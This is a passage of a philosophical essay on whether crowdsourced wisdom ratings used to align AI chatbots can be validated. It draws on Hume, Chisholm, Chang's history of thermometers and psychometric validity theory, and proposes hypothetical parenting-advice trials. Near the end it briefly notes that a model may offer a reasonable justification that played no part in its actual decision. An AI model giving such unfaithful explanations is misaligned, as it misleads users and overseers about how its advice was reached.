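The objection is correct, but it doesn't make outcomes useless, because people who disagree about values often accept some of the same outcomes. Supporters of discipline and of curiosity would probably both like the boy to learn to read well, sleep enough and argue less with his parents. Let *d*ₖ be how far curiosity is ahead on outcome *k*, in standard deviations, and *w*ₖ the importance that someone attaches to that outcome. The overall advantage of curiosity is then

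*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

If curiosity is ahead on every outcome, this sum is positive for any non-negative weights, so both sides would have to accept the result.

A mixed result is more likely. If curiosity scores 0.3 higher on enjoyment but 0.2 lower on finished homework, it scores higher overall only for people who give enjoyment more than 40% of the total weight. Researchers can report that threshold and let readers apply their own weights. Readers may still disagree about values, but that dispute is narrower than the original one.

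Alexandrova similarly advises researchers to make the value judgments in their measures explicit, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected. For homework, that could mean asking parents from both camps, and some children, to agree on a list of outcomes before the study begins.

Much less of this is possible in the abortion scenario. People on both sides might agree that the girl should have someone to talk to and shouldn't feel pressured. But someone who believes that abortion is killing won't accept her later happiness as evidence that it was right. Outcomes that both sides value can help us judge the manner of a chatbot's advice, but not the moral question behind it.

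### A trial of homework advice

Values cards describe what a chatbot should attend to, so the natural experiment is to give people a chatbot that follows the cards. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues expected to learn soon whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's release notes for WiseLLama-8B contain no test of how people fared with its advice. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide AI agents "in ways users would endorse".

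A trial could recruit parents of ten-year-olds who refuse to do their homework and randomly assign them to one of two chatbots for a school term. Both chatbots would run on the same model, but one would follow the "Inspiring Discipline" card and the other "Igniting Curiosity". Parents wouldn't know which value the public had rated wiser. Teachers, who wouldn't know which chatbot a family had, would report how much homework each child finished. Parents and children would separately record arguments and sleep. Six months after the chatbots were switched off, they would say whether they were glad of the approach they had tried. Researchers would also need to record what parents did, because if most ignored the advice, the groups would look alike even if one value was wiser.

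About 250 families in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The result would be useful evidence about discipline and curiosity, but very little evidence about wisdom ratings in general. If curiosity is both rated higher and more common than discipline, popularity would have predicted its success just as well as the ratings did.

To distinguish ratings from prevalence as predictors, the trial would need many pairs of values about homework, including plenty in which raters prefer the less common value. The partial-correlation test could then show whether ratings predict a value's success when prevalence is held fixed, using the trial's results in place of the experts' verdicts.

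The study would involve 2,000 families, 50 for each of the 40 pairs. The result for any one pair would be imprecise, since only 25 families would receive each kind of advice. If the true differences between values were typically about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers measured every family before the term to reduce noise, random error would still reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed one of about 0.5. An observed partial correlation of 0.5 across 40 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.70, so the trial could probably detect a strong relationship but might easily miss a weak one.

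## Whether judgments can be validated by other judgments

Researchers could test the crowd's ratings by asking an ethicist, an experienced parent, a rater in Nigeria or a rater in 2036 whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, but they would be assuming that these people are good judges of such questions. Even a trial of homework advice depends on someone's judgment about which outcomes count as success.

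Validating ratings of wisdom against a criterion is circular. The comparison can show whether the ratings reflect wisdom only if the criterion does too. To establish that it does, researchers have to judge that it favours wiser values or that the people behind it judge wisely, and these are the kind of judgments they set out to test.

### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), faced the same difficulty with art. He thought beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind, yet he found it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. His standard was the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

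Hume illustrates delicate taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men try a barrel of wine and call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

In Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste," two men praise a wine but complain that it tastes slightly of leather or iron, and a key on a leather thong is later found in the barrel. The key proves that the men noticed something real, but not that the wine would have been better without it. Similarly, a child psychologist's record of correct predictions can show that she notices something real about children, but not that her judgments about what is good for them are right.

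Windsor's *Not Circular* (2023) discusses a well-known objection from Kivy's *Hume's standard of taste* (1967), that Hume's account of good art is circular. Good art is whatever good critics approve of, good critics are those with the five qualities Hume lists, and we recognize critics with those qualities by their approval of good art. Kivy thought Hume could mostly escape this circle, since people can recognize good sense or a lack of prejudice without knowing a critic's taste in art. Windsor agrees about those two qualities but not about delicacy. To know that a critic notices the features that make a painting good, we need to know which features those are. A moral panel has the same problem. Researchers can test whether panellists are well informed, but it is harder to test whether they notice what matters most in a family's quarrel about homework.

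Windsor thinks Hume avoids circularity through the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in London, and nobody had to identify the true judges first. Critics can draw general rules from works that last, and use those rules to show whose taste is more delicate. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, a disciple's far hand is too large. If a visitor points this out to a friend who accepts the rule about proportion but hadn't noticed the hand, the visitor has some claim to more delicate taste. Windsor admits that the test of time is imperfect, since Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

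The test is even weaker for moral views, because people accepted slavery for about as long as they have admired Homer. Hume didn't apply it to morals. He admired Homer's poetry but complained about the "want of humanity and of decency" in its characters, and he thought readers who are confident in their own moral standard are right to keep it.

He also noticed that some moral agreement is only verbal. Everyone approves of virtue because the word "virtue" already implies praise. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise truthfulness, but Homer's Ulysses often lies needlessly, while Ulysses' son, in Fénelon's version, would rather risk his life than lie. The card titles "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity" also imply praise, so a panel and a crowd might agree only because both prefer the sound of one title. It would be safer to show the panel the list of things each card tells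 people to attend to, without the title.

Kivy also argued that saying critics have good sense is partly praising them, so even if everyone agreed about who has it, someone would still have to judge that it makes them better critics. Hume's answer was that everyone values such qualities. This is plausible for good sense, but Windsor doubts that the agreement is universal.

### Clear cases and hard ones

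The same circle arises for beliefs in general, including those about art and morals. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, compares beliefs to a pile of apples. We can sort good apples from bad ones because we know how good apples look and taste. To sort true beliefs from false ones we need a method, and to know that the method is good we have to check that it sorts them correctly. But if we can already tell which are which, it is unclear why we need the method.

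Chisholm considers three responses. Sceptics conclude that we can't know anything. Those he calls methodists start with a method, such as trusting only what comes from the senses, and accept whatever it implies. Particularists start with things they are sure of, such as "this is a hand", and work out their methods from those. Chisholm objects that methodists adopt a very general rule without giving any reason for choosing it. He is a particularist himself, though he admits that every solution is unappealing in the end.

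A methodist about wisdom ratings might trust whatever ethicists agree on, and would then have to explain why ethicists are better judges than, for instance, grandparents. A particularist would begin with pairs of values where the answer is hardly in doubt. For example, a researcher could add a story about a parent who used to humiliate a child for making mistakes and now helps the child correct them, and another in which the parent changes from helping to humiliating. If many raters called the second change a gain in wisdom, the researcher would have good reason to distrust their other votes.

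Clear cases can expose bad judges, but judging them correctly doesn't show that someone is good at hard cases. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov explain why in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* by comparing moral judgment to face recognition. A system trained on many correctly labelled photographs of Barack Obama may recognize him even in a blurry picture. The same system may fail to recognize Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, in a sharp picture if the people who labelled its photographs didn't know who he was. Engineers can discover this failure because they have other ways of finding out who is in a picture.

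With a controversial moral question, we can't tell whether people have the understanding they need but find the case hard, like someone trying to recognize Obama in a blurry picture, or lack that understanding, like someone who doesn't know Rudd looking at a sharp picture of him. For example, people who see that humiliating a child is wrong may understand enough to choose between discipline and curiosity, or their whole society may have a blind spot about childhood.

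### A circle that can end in failure

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that our senses are reliable. Suppose we collect many reports of what people have seen and check each one. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, we go and look, or examine a photograph. If 97% of the reports are correct, that seems to be good evidence that our senses are reliable. Unlike "it is raining, therefore it is raining", this argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. But we had to trust our senses to check the reports, which Alston calls epistemic circularity.

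He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that sight is reliable. But it can't persuade someone who doubts the senses altogether. He also saw that the argument is little help in deciding what to trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he later pointed out that if crystal balls are reliable, we can use them to show that they are, too.

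The encyclopedia also describes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Whenever she looks at it, she notes the reading and, because she believes it, also notes that the tank contains that amount. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, calls this a "no-lose investigation" because it could never count against the gauge, and he suggests that such an investigation can't support the gauge either.

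Roxanne could use a dipstick instead. She would still rely on her eyes, but not on the gauge, and the stick might come out dry when the gauge reads "full".

Nobody can test all of moral judgment without relying on some of it, just as Alston argued about the senses. But the crowd's voting on GPT-4's stories is one narrow way of making moral judgments, and researchers can check it against others, as Roxanne can check the gauge with a dipstick. They might compare the votes with what parents think after living with each approach for a year. This wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts all moral judgment, but it could help someone who only doubts the crowd's.

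The moral graph's coherence is partly a product of the method, because the team doesn't draw arrows that would create a loop. That makes it weaker evidence that the underlying judgments are sound. Researchers can also make a fair test impossible to fail by how they interpret the results. If they treat agreement with ethicists as confirmation, but would have dismissed disagreement as a sign that ethicists are out of touch, they have learned nothing from the comparison.

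A test result supports the ratings only if it would be more likely when they reflect wisdom than when they don't. A test doesn't meet this condition just because the ratings could fail it, since they could also fail to match a series of coin tosses. There are three main arguments that comparisons with other judgments can meet the condition.

### Starting with a bad thermometer

The first argument is that people have built good measures from poor ones before. Early thermometer makers had no correct temperatures to check their instruments against. A typical maker marked the liquid's level at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal parts. But liquids expand differently, so thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. According to NYU lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), when a mercury thermometer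 read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

To find out which was right, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands as its temperature rises. But they couldn't measure that without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without solving this problem. He compared thermometers of the same type, reasoning that an instrument can't be right if another of that type gives a different reading in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made with different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that, in Chang's view, this was not a final proof, and that Regnault still had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

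Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. In The HPS Podcast's summary, people begin from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. People had some trust in the first thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they could feel, but they now trust thermometers over their own skin. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows that it has one temperature.

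Wisdom ratings could improve in a similar way. Researchers might ask about discipline and curiosity in several forms, such as GPT-4's story, a story by a parent, and the two cards without a story. If the answers depended heavily on the form, at least some forms would be bad instruments. They could keep the forms that agreed best, use them to learn which raters are most consistent, and then use those raters to improve the questions.

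The main objection is that consistent instruments may still measure the wrong thing. Popularity is probably easier to measure consistently than wisdom, so researchers who dropped every question with unstable answers might keep the questions that best measure popularity. Dawid and Skene's method, which also works by repeated correction, has the same weakness.

Physicists also had more evidence than agreement among thermometers. They found laws connecting temperature with pressure, the melting of solids and the efficiency of engines. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular liquid or gas. To validate wisdom ratings in the same way, researchers would have to find out what the ratings should be connected with besides each other.

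### A network of expected results

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed such connections as the basis for trusting psychological tests. No single criterion can show that a test measures anxiety, for example, because nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. But a theory of anxiety implies that scores should rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment and match what friends notice. If most of these predictions hold, the test and the theory both gain support. If one fails, researchers have to work out whether to revise the test or the theory.

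In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a test must not agree too closely with measures of other things. They recommended measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Researchers could apply this to the moral graph by using an online questionnaire and interviews to measure how wise people consider each value and how many people hold it, with each method covering both traits. The table shows two invented sets of results.

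| Correlation between online wisdom ratings and | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom ratings from interviews | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Popularity, measured online | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Popularity, measured in interviews | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Whether a correlation of 0.50 between the two sets of wisdom ratings is encouraging depends on how closely those ratings also agree with popularity. In the first column, the online wisdom ratings agree more closely with the online measure of popularity than with the other wisdom ratings, so they may mainly reflect popularity or something about how people answer online questionnaires. In the second column, the two sets of wisdom ratings agree with each other more closely than they agree with either measure of popularity.

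Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the whole approach in 2004. They argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is supposed to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Correlations can't establish this on their own. Among primary-school children, for instance, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Shoe size might therefore have many of the correlations expected of a reading test without measuring reading.

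This is a serious objection to wisdom ratings, because it is unclear how one value's being wiser than another could cause anyone to vote for it. One fairly clear possibility is that raters report on their own experience. Under the definition that Klingefjord and colleagues use, whether parents still need to fall back on discipline once they have learned to follow their child's curiosity is partly a fact about those parents, and that fact could cause them to report that they no longer need discipline. But most raters are judging a story about a fictional person, so if their votes reflect anything about real families, it has to come from what they have experienced or learned elsewhere.

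Researchers could test part of this by writing two versions of the astronomy story with the same cheerful tone, one of which mentions that the narrator still needs a strict timetable to get anything done. If the votes hardly changed, raters would probably be responding to the tone. If far fewer raters called the change a gain in wisdom when the timetable was mentioned, raters would at least be paying attention to what the definition is about, though they might still be wrong about real parents.

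### When independent sources agree

The third argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if several unrelated sources all made the same mistake. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale gave temperatures that were much too high. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. Nobody had shown that objects cool, or that air expands, exactly as these methods assumed. According to NYU slides, Chang concluded that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the rival methods' main strength was their agreement with one another.

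An invented example shows how much such agreement could be worth for the moral graph. Suppose it is equally likely that the ratings track wisdom and that they don't. Researchers compare them with four criteria: ethicists, experienced parents, raters in another culture and later raters. Each criterion has a 0.7 chance of agreeing with the ratings if they track wisdom and a 0.5 chance if they don't. Then

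new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if ratings track wisdom) / (chance if they don't)

Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Starting from even odds, four agreements give odds of 1.4⁴, or about 3.84 to 1, a probability of about 79%. The table gives the other possibilities.

| Criteria that agree with the ratings | Probability that the ratings track wisdom |
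|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 79% |
| 3 of 4 | 62% |
| 2 of 4 | 41% |
| 1 of 4 | 23% |
| None | 11% |

If the ratings agree with only two of the four criteria, the probability that they are good falls below 50%, because good ratings should have agreed with about three. Researchers would therefore be wrong, in this example, to report two agreements as partial support for the ratings.

The calculation assumes that the criteria are independent. If all four groups took their opinion from the same bestselling book on parenting, they would count as one source, and their agreement would raise the probability only to 1.4/2.4, or about 58%. If the ethicists and parents relied on one book while the foreign and later raters relied on another, there would be two sources and the probability would be about 66%. Even if the criteria were fully independent, nine would have to agree to raise the probability above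 95%.

A more serious objection is that the figure of 0.5 assumes the criteria will agree with the ratings only by chance if the ratings don't track wisdom. But if both the ratings and the criteria favour popular values, they will often agree anyway. If the probability of agreement without wisdom is 0.65, four agreements raise the probability that the ratings track wisdom to only 57%. If it is 0.7, they don't raise it at all. If it is 0.8, because shared popular values produce more agreement than wisdom would, four agreements lower the probability to 37%.

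The figure of 0.7 also depends on the criteria having some connection with wisdom. If ethicists are no better than chance at recognizing it, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them researchers consult. The validation is therefore still circular, but it requires a weaker assumption. Researchers need several criteria that are each somewhat better than chance and wouldn't all go wrong in the same way, rather than one that they already know to be right.

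Researchers can make agreement between judges stronger evidence by choosing judges whose likely biases differ. Parents who have spent years enforcing strict routines have a motive to defend discipline. Raters in a country where discipline is a popular value would favour it if they were following fashion. If both groups still judged curiosity to be wiser, their agreement would be much harder to explain as an error than agreement between two groups that already liked curiosity. However, some shared sources of bias, such as a common evolutionary origin, are hard to remove.

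### What makes one value wiser than another

How to interpret this evidence depends on what it means for one value to be wiser than another. Realists, constructivists and expressivists give different answers. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that work on AI systems as moral experts has neglected such questions.

Realists treat judgments as evidence of moral truth, as thermometer readings are evidence of temperature. In their view, if curiosity is wiser, it would remain so even if every ethicist, parent and rater denied it. The calculation with four criteria fits this view best, and so does the worry about shared bias, because even complete agreement could be mistaken.

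Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions. On one version, curiosity is wiser if well-informed people who reasoned carefully and treated one another as equals would agree that it is. Their agreement would make the value wiser, rather than being evidence of some further fact. On this view, researchers should ask whether the actual raters are close enough to those conditions. In the 2023 trial they probably weren't, because the median participant spent 15 minutes and never discussed the stories with anyone else.

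It is easier to find out whether raters were informed and had time to think than whether they recognized an independent moral truth. But constructivists have to choose which conditions matter, and that choice is a value judgment. For example, they might disagree about whether to include only people who have raised children or the children as well. What makes something true also differs from how we find out that it is true. Windsor cites Jeffrey Wieand's suggestion that the verdicts of Hume's true judges might make some works beautiful even if we had no good way of identifying the judges. Similarly, an ideal agreement about homework could exist without anyone knowing what it was.

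Expressivists think that people who call curiosity wiser are mainly expressing an attitude, such as approval or a plan to act in a certain way, rather than describing a fact. On a simple version of this view, the ratings have nothing to measure, so the objection from Borsboom and his colleagues succeeds. But expressivists such as Simon Blackburn argue that people can still criticize their own attitudes. A parent who says "I might be wrong about discipline" can mean that they might give up their attitude if they had more knowledge or sympathy. Researchers could test for such changes by giving raters sound information about children's motivation, letting them hear from children, and asking them again. The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements and which as manipulation.

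Many of the same studies are therefore worth doing on all three views. The views differ most when every study has the same result. A realist would still have to accept that everyone might be wrong, while a constructivist could say there was nothing more to find out, as long as the judges had met the right conditions.

Hume adds that sometimes neither side is wrong, which is compatible with all three views. He thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody should try to settle which preference is correct. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) proposes that, for Hume, the true judges set the standard because their verdicts include such blameless differences, not because they all agree. If the choice between discipline and curiosity is partly a matter of temperament, a good panel should split, and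 a researcher would be wrong to treat the split as a failure of the ratings. The graph would need a way to record that neither value is wiser.

### Taylor's smaller claim

The moral graph relies on an idea from Charles Taylor that seems to avoid much of this dispute. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor argued that moral reasoning usually compares two positions without proving that either is absolutely correct. On his account, moving from one to the other is a gain if it resolves a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something the old position left out. Klingefjord and colleagues call such a gain in wisdom "locally justified".

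In the homework case, it would be enough for a parent to show that discipline was meant to help the boy grow, that it was exhausting him instead, and that following his interests helped him grow without exhausting him. The parent wouldn't have to prove that curiosity is the right basis for raising children. This argument appeals to something the parent cared about from the start. It is close to Chisholm's particularism because it begins with a specific improvement rather than a general test for wisdom.

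An argument of this kind can fail. Suppose parents who moved from discipline to curiosity can explain what was right about valuing discipline and what they had overlooked, while parents who moved the other way can say only that they got tired. That difference would support the arrow from discipline to curiosity. But if both groups can explain equally well what was wrong with their earlier value, neither change is clearly a gain. This often happens with larger changes of mind. People who find religious faith may say they had overlooked something important when they doubted, and people who lose it may say they had believed because they were confused.

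Taylor also thought people become convinced of such gains by living through them, which raters who read a two-minute story haven't done. When Klingefjord and colleagues explain how one value corrects another, they write that "many people would consider" the person who made the change to have learned something. That makes popular opinion the test of whether a gain has occurred, which Taylor's argument doesn't require.

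A series of local improvements may not be an improvement overall. A parent might move from discipline to curiosity because it serves the child's growth better, and then from curiosity to contentment because it serves the child's happiness better. Each change could be an improvement in its own terms, but contentment might do little for the child's growth. PageRank gives higher scores to values at the end of such chains, which is justified only if each step preserves what mattered in the earlier ones. Researchers could check this by asking raters to compare the first and last values in a chain directly.

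### Wise values and legitimate ones

Even if nobody can establish that the ratings track wisdom, people might have another reason to accept them. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two reasons for accepting an AI system's decision on a controversial moral question. People have a moral-epistemic reason if the decision is likely to be correct, as when they defer to a surgeon. They have a political reason if it comes from a fair democratic procedure, as when they accept an election result they think is a mistake.

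Schuster and Kilov conclude that crowdsourcing provides neither. It doesn't provide the first because crowds can share errors that nobody can independently detect, or the second because the people who supply the judgments don't deliberate together or vote on a policy. Suppose a community disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list for an organ. After a public debate and a referendum, the losing side would have a political reason to accept the result. It would have much less reason to accept a system that had learned a rule from thousands of judgments about individual patients, because none of the people who made those judgments could have known what rule would result.

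The moral graph does somewhat better on legitimacy. Its arrows are open to inspection, and participants can see which values they are voting on. The finding that 89% thought their own value's position was fair is also more relevant to legitimacy than to wisdom. But the participants didn't deliberate, and 500 people can't consent for everyone else. Training a model on the graph would add a problem that Schuster and Kilov raise about written constitutions for AI: even if the public chose the principles democratically, it couldn't foresee how a model would apply them.

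Schuster and Kilov suggest making AI systems more like public health officials, who are unelected and have no special claim to moral expertise. People can accept such officials' decisions because elected bodies oversee them and because they have to give reasons that others can challenge. For a chatbot that advises parents, this could mean showing which values card influenced its advice and letting parents contest it. Schuster and Kilov warn that a model may give a reasonable justification that played no part in its decision, so the explanation would also have to match how the model actually reached the advice.
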